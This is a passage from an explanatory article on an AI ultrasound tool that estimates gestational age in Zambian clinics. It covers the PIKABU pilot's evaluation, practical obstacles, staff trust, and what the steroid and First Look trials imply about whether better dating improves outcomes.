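After the scan, the health worker tells the woman her estimated due date and writes it on her antenatal card and in the clinic's register. Staff elsewhere can then use the result from the card without doing another scan. Suppose the tool estimates on 1 March that a woman is exactly 24 weeks pregnant. Her due date is 16 weeks later, on 21 June. If she arrives at a hospital in labour on 3 May, a nurse can count back seven weeks from the due date and find that she is 33 weeks pregnant.

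After 28 weeks, counting forward from an earlier estimate on the patient's card is more accurate than scanning her again. The model's average error roughly doubles after that point, while an error on the card stays the same size. But a serious mistake, such as an estimate from a twin pregnancy, will also stay on the card until someone questions it.

The US indication excludes this use, but it does not bind Zambia's health ministry, which supports the programme. Without the tool, gestational age there is often estimated from a patient's uncertain memory of her last menstrual period.

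### What PIKABU measures

In September 2026, Gazzetta and colleagues published the plan for evaluating the pilot, without results. Data collection began in June 2024 and was due to last about two years. The researchers visit each facility before the launch and then roughly every four months.

- **Acceptability** is whether patients and staff find the scans worthwhile and trust them. Before the launch, the researchers hold group discussions with pregnant women and with male and female members of the community. They interview staff before and after it, and survey 15 to 30 women per facility in each later round.
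- **Feasibility** is whether the clinic can carry out the scans. A researcher follows women through their first antenatal visit and times each step, including waiting. The team also counts the AI scans in the two weeks before each round and asks staff about equipment, staffing and referrals.
- **Fidelity** is whether staff carry out the programme as planned. Observers check whether they tell the woman her due date, the gestational age and the heartbeat result, and whether they record the findings. The survey asks women if they understood the results.

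These measures should show where the process fails. For example, if staff perform the scans but leave the due date off the card, the scans don't help the hospital. The researchers send each facility a summary after every round so that it can fix such problems.

The evaluation does not measure whether the dates are correct or whether mothers and babies do better. It also has no comparison clinics, so if women start antenatal care earlier after the launch, the scans may not be the reason. The researchers chose facilities where they expected the programme to be feasible and staff to accept it, and PIKABU pays for probes, supplies, mobile data, technical support and supervision. Good results would show that the scans can work with this support, but not that an ordinary clinic could continue them after the project ends.

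### Obstacles in antenatal clinics

In *Feasibility and acceptability of point-of-care ultrasound delivered by midwives*, Payesa, Seyama and colleagues (2025) report introducing the Butterfly iQ probe in ten health centres in Blantyre District, Malawi. The midwives did ordinary scans without the AI tool, but they had problems with power and staffing that a clinic using the tool would also face.

Of the 40 midwives in the analysis, 21 found the battery life acceptable. The share was 38% at urban centres and 68% at rural ones, probably because the urban centres had more women to scan. Unreliable electricity, trouble charging the devices and poor internet access made the devices harder to use in rural clinics. Blind sweeps might use less battery power because each scan is short, but the battery could still run out at a clinic with 20 patients and a power cut.

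Training took a large share of the effort. Midwives spent five days in class and watched demonstrations on a hospital ward. Each then did at least ten scans at their own clinic, supervised by a trainee obstetrician, over two weeks or more. The hospital excused the trainee obstetricians from their usual duties, which would be hard to repeat across a country. At the first quality check, after 8 hours of practice, half of the scans met the standard. After about 40 hours, 72% did. The share was still 72% after more than 120 hours, although a different assessor did that check.

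Gazzetta and colleagues describe high staff turnover and a reliance on volunteers and temporary workers in Zambian clinics. The AI tool has a clear advantage in these conditions because UNC's novices needed one day of training to match sonographers at dating before 28 weeks. If a midwife leaves, training a replacement to record blind sweeps takes much less time than training one to measure a fetal head, though the replacement must still learn to find a heartbeat.

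Shorter training doesn't guarantee good sweeps. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes a pilot in Sierra Leone in which 81 health workers in seven facilities used a smartphone-based AI ultrasound device to record 2,315 sets of sweeps. Of these, 84% were good enough for analysis. Workers with more skill, and those who had watched tutorial videos, did better. UNC's 2024 trial had almost no failed examinations, but its software made novices repeat poor sweeps on the spot. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest clinics should expect more failures than the trial had.

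Adding a scan also lengthens the visit. The women in the Malawi study spent an average of about three hours at the health centre, and 36% felt their time with the midwife was too long. Even so, 99% thought the scan was important. Payesa and colleagues caution that some women may have answered positively to please the staff.

### Trust and responsibility

Della Ripa, Santos and Walker (2025), in *AI-enabled obstetric point-of-care ultrasound as an emerging technology*, surveyed and interviewed about 40 midwives, doctors, researchers and programme staff, most of them living in Kenya, Uganda, Nigeria, Burkina Faso or Zambia. They described a future device that would use six blind sweeps to report gestational age, twins, the position of the fetus and placenta, and the amount of amniotic fluid. Participants were positive about point-of-care ultrasound both with and without AI, but less so about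 the AI version.

| Would it improve … | Ordinary handheld ultrasound | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Antenatal attendance | 75% agreed | 65% agreed |
| Trust between women and health workers | 82% agreed | 60% agreed |
| Health workers' confidence in their decisions | 85% agreed | 70% agreed |

The gap was largest for trust. Based on the interviews, this may be because many women come to see their baby, and a blind sweep may not produce a clear picture to show them. One participant expected women to ask whether this was "the only thing that you've done". In PIKABU, the heartbeat check may help because it gives the health worker an image to share.

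Some participants worried that staff would lose clinical skill by relying on the software. A midwife with no ultrasound training has no scanning skill to lose, but if she relies on the tool for dating, she might stop asking about the last period or carefully measuring the height of the uterus. She has no other way to spot an implausible estimate. If the tool gives 22 weeks but the woman's dates and uterine height both suggest 30, the midwife should doubt the result and ask for a full scan.

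Participants also raised concerns about data security and legal liability, to which Gazzetta and colleagues add data ownership. A clinic needs to know who can open the uploaded videos and whether a company may use them to train new models. It also needs a rule for who is responsible if a wrong estimate leads to harm: the midwife, the clinic that told her to use the tool, or the manufacturer. For the Butterfly tool, the question of responsibility is more pressing where a ministry asks staff to use the estimate in a way the US label excludes.

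### How a date could change the outcome

An accurate estimate of gestational age helps a mother or baby only if it leads to a better decision that someone can carry out. The clearest example is the decision to give steroids before a preterm birth. Doctors inject the mother with a drug such as dexamethasone, which crosses the placenta and helps the baby's lungs mature. The baby benefits if it is born early, usually within about a week of the injection. If the pregnancy is nearly at term, the baby gains little and is exposed to the drug's risks.

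Suppose a clinic gives steroids only before 34 weeks, and 100 women who are all exactly 36 weeks pregnant have contractions. The clinic would treat a woman by mistake if its estimate was more than two weeks too low. In the novice group of UNC's 2022 study, dating by last menstrual period (LMP) was wrong by more than two weeks for 45% of women. If half of those errors were too low, a clinic that dated by LMP would mistakenly treat about 22 of the 100 women.

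In the 2024 trial, the model's estimate at 28 to 36 weeks was off by more than two weeks for about 9% of women. On the same assumption, the model would put only 4 or 5 of the 100 in the treatment group. The difference from the LMP is large enough to matter, although the model's true number could be higher because gestational age is harder to estimate at 36 weeks than earlier in that range. The LMP would also do better among women who report it early.

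If the tool relies on fetal size, the remaining mistakes would be concentrated in fetuses that are small or large for their age. Growth-restricted fetuses at 36 weeks would be the most likely to get steroids by mistake, and large fetuses at 33 weeks would be the most likely to miss them.

### The steroid trials

Two large trials of steroids in poorer countries had opposite results. Fernando Althabe and colleagues published the first, the Antenatal Corticosteroids Trial (ACT), in *The Lancet* in 2015. They randomly assigned communities in six countries to usual care or to a programme that supplied health workers with dexamethasone and trained them to identify women at risk of preterm birth. Health workers dated the pregnancies by LMP or, if the woman did not know it, with a tape measure.

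WHO ran the second trial, ACTION-I, and published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. Hospitals enrolled women at risk of early preterm birth, used ultrasound to establish gestational age, and randomly assigned each woman to dexamethasone or a placebo.

| | ACT | ACTION-I |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 101 communities in six countries | 29 hospitals in five countries |
| Size | About 98,000 live births | 2,852 women |
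| Weeks of pregnancy for treatment | Up to 36 | 26 weeks to 33 weeks 6 days |
| Dating | LMP or tape measure | Ultrasound |
| Newborn deaths with steroids or the steroid programme | 27.4 per 1,000 live births | 196 per 1,000 |
| Newborn deaths in the comparison group | 23.9 per 1,000 live births | 235 per 1,000 |
| Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | 1.12 (1.02 to 1.22) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.97) |

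Death rates are much higher in ACTION-I because all the women in that trial were at risk of giving birth early, while ACT included every birth in the communities. The programme in ACT was associated with 3.5 extra newborn deaths per 1,000 live births, and steroids in ACTION-I prevented 39 deaths per 1,000 babies.

Poor dating plausibly explains part of the ACT result. The researchers considered the dates too unreliable to identify preterm births, so they used very low birth weight (the smallest 5% of babies) as a stand-in. Death rates among these small babies were about the same in both groups, at 225 and 232 per 1,000, even though far more of their mothers received steroids under the programme. Many women who received steroids went on to have larger babies, who stood to benefit little from the treatment.

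But the trials differed in other ways that could matter as much:

- **Care of the newborn.** The ACTION-I hospitals could look after preterm babies. Many births in ACT took place at home or in clinics with little equipment.
- **Certainty that birth was near.** Women in ACTION-I were expected to give birth within 48 hours. Health workers in ACT treated a broader group, many of whom did not give birth soon.
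- **Infection.** Steroids can weaken the body's response to infection. ACTION-I excluded women with signs of severe infection, while suspected maternal infections were more common in ACT's programme group than in its comparison group.
- **What the researchers tested.** ACT tested a whole programme for promoting steroids, and ACTION-I tested the drug against a placebo.

Comparing the two trials therefore cannot show how many deaths better dating would have prevented in ACT. WHO currently recommends steroids from 24 to 34 weeks only if staff can date the pregnancy accurately, preterm birth is likely within a week, the mother has no sign of infection, and she and the baby can get adequate care.

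Clinics that have no way to date a pregnancy other than the Butterfly tool often cannot care for a preterm baby, so an accurate date may not make steroids safe there. PIKABU's solution is to record the date on the woman's antenatal card. A health centre can date the pregnancy at 22 weeks, and a better-equipped hospital can use that date at 31 weeks, but only if the woman brings her card and reaches the hospital in time.

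### The First Look trial

The First Look trial tested whether ultrasound in ordinary antenatal care improves outcomes. Robert Goldenberg and colleagues published the results in the obstetrics journal *BJOG* in 2018. They randomly assigned clusters of communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guatemala, Kenya, Pakistan and Zambia to standard care with or without two ultrasound scans. Local health workers learned to use the scans to date pregnancies and check for complications such as twins and a misplaced placenta. They referred women with problems to hospital.

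Over 24 months, 24,263 births occurred in the 28 ultrasound clusters and 23,160 in the 28 comparison clusters. In the ultrasound clusters, 78% of women had at least one scan and 60% had two. The main outcome combined maternal deaths, life-threatening maternal complications, stillbirths and newborn deaths. Its relative risk with ultrasound was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). These results show no benefit, and a reduction in risk of more than about 3% is unlikely.

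Health workers referred 9% of women because of something they saw on a scan, and 71% of those women went to the hospital, or about 6 in every 100 women overall. But women with complicated pregnancies were no more likely to give birth in a hospital in the ultrasound clusters than in the other clusters. The scans were unlikely to save lives if they did not change where these women gave birth, or if the hospitals could not treat them well.

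First Look's result is discouraging for a tool that reports only an age, since the trial's scans gave more information and still showed no benefit. It does not rule out a benefit from dating, because the trial did not pair the scans with a programme to use the dates, for example to give steroids at the right time. The tool could help more than First Look's scans did in a hospital that has good newborn care but treats the wrong women because of inaccurate dates.

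Butterfly's preliminary figures from South Africa conflict with First Look's results but are much weaker evidence. In Eastern Cape province, according to the company, maternal mortality fell by 20.6% and stillbirths by 1.13% in the 12 months after midwives learned to do ordinary scans. There was no comparison group, and Butterfly acknowledges that other changes may have contributed. Maternal deaths are also rare enough that a province with 100 one year could plausibly have 80 the next by chance, with no change in care.

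The company also reports that after the probes arrived, more Kenyan women came for antenatal care before 24 weeks of pregnancy. If the scans caused this, it would be a benefit, because dating is more accurate earlier in pregnancy. First Look found no difference in antenatal attendance, which is a different measure from how early women attend. PIKABU's register reviews record gestational age at the first visit and could show whether women in Zambia also come earlier.

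### What a better trial could measure

A trial that uses deaths as its main outcome would have to be enormous. Suppose 25 in every 1,000 newborns die and better dating prevents one death in 20, which lowers the rate to 23.75. With the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the 5% significance level), the number of births needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × (0.025 × 0.975 + 0.02375 × 0.97625) ÷ 0.00125² ≈ 240,000

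That is about ten times the size of First Look, before any allowance for women in the same community having similar outcomes.

Researchers could learn more quickly by measuring treatment decisions, such as the share of women given steroids who give birth before 34 weeks. If the tool raised that share from 50% to 65%, about 170 treated women in each group would be enough to detect the change under the same assumptions. The trial would need a reliable reference date for every woman, ideally from an early scan that the treating staff could not see. It would also need to count women who should have received steroids but did not, because a clinic could raise the share by treating fewer women.

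Participants in Della Ripa and colleagues' study similarly ranked accuracy in different populations and effects on antenatal care above mortality as research priorities. This ranking is sensible for the next few years. A health ministry should still be careful about promising fewer deaths based on such results, since First Look shows how easily the steps that should follow a scan can fail.

### Whether a dating tool could displace fuller scans

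The Butterfly tool reports only gestational age. A health ministry that buys it might put off training midwives to do a fuller scan, and a woman who has had "an ultrasound" might see no need for another. When Della Ripa and colleagues asked participants which findings an AI device should report, 88% rated the heartbeat very important, compared with 85% each for twins and the position of the placenta, 80% for the position of the fetus and 70% for gestational age.

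The UNC team concedes that the tool is narrow. Gazzetta and colleagues argue that dating pregnancies is one of the few uses of AI in antenatal ultrasound that have been rigorously tested, and that introducing it now lays a foundation for others. Clinics that have probes and trained staff and already scan during visits could add new software as it becomes available. UNC joined Butterfly's marketplace for outside developers in 2023. DeVivo told investors that DeepEcho, another developer in the marketplace, hoped to have a broader prenatal tool cleared by the end of 2026.

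The reply is convincing for clinics like PIKABU's four health centres, which had no ultrasound service to displace, but weaker where a country could afford to train midwives in basic scanning instead. Midwives in Malawi learned to measure the fetus and check its position as well as date the pregnancy. A fuller scan is worth more to the woman only if the midwife does it well, and at the last check more than a quarter of their scans fell below the standard. Only one of the seven third-trimester scans in that check met the standard.

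Clinics can use the same probe for blind sweeps and live imaging. A midwife could date the pregnancy with blind sweeps and spend her training time learning to recognise the heartbeat, twins and the position of the fetus on a live image. Doing this is easier than measuring an exact slice through the fetal head. PIKABU already teaches staff to recognise the heartbeat. Teaching them to look for twins as well would add a check that the dating tool depends on.

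PIKABU could also test whether the new scan displaces better ones, since its register reviews include the reasons for referral. A fall in referrals for dating alone would spare women a trip. If referrals for bleeding, suspected twins or an abnormal fetal position also fell, and the clinic was not finding these problems itself, the new scan would be keeping women from a better one that they needed.
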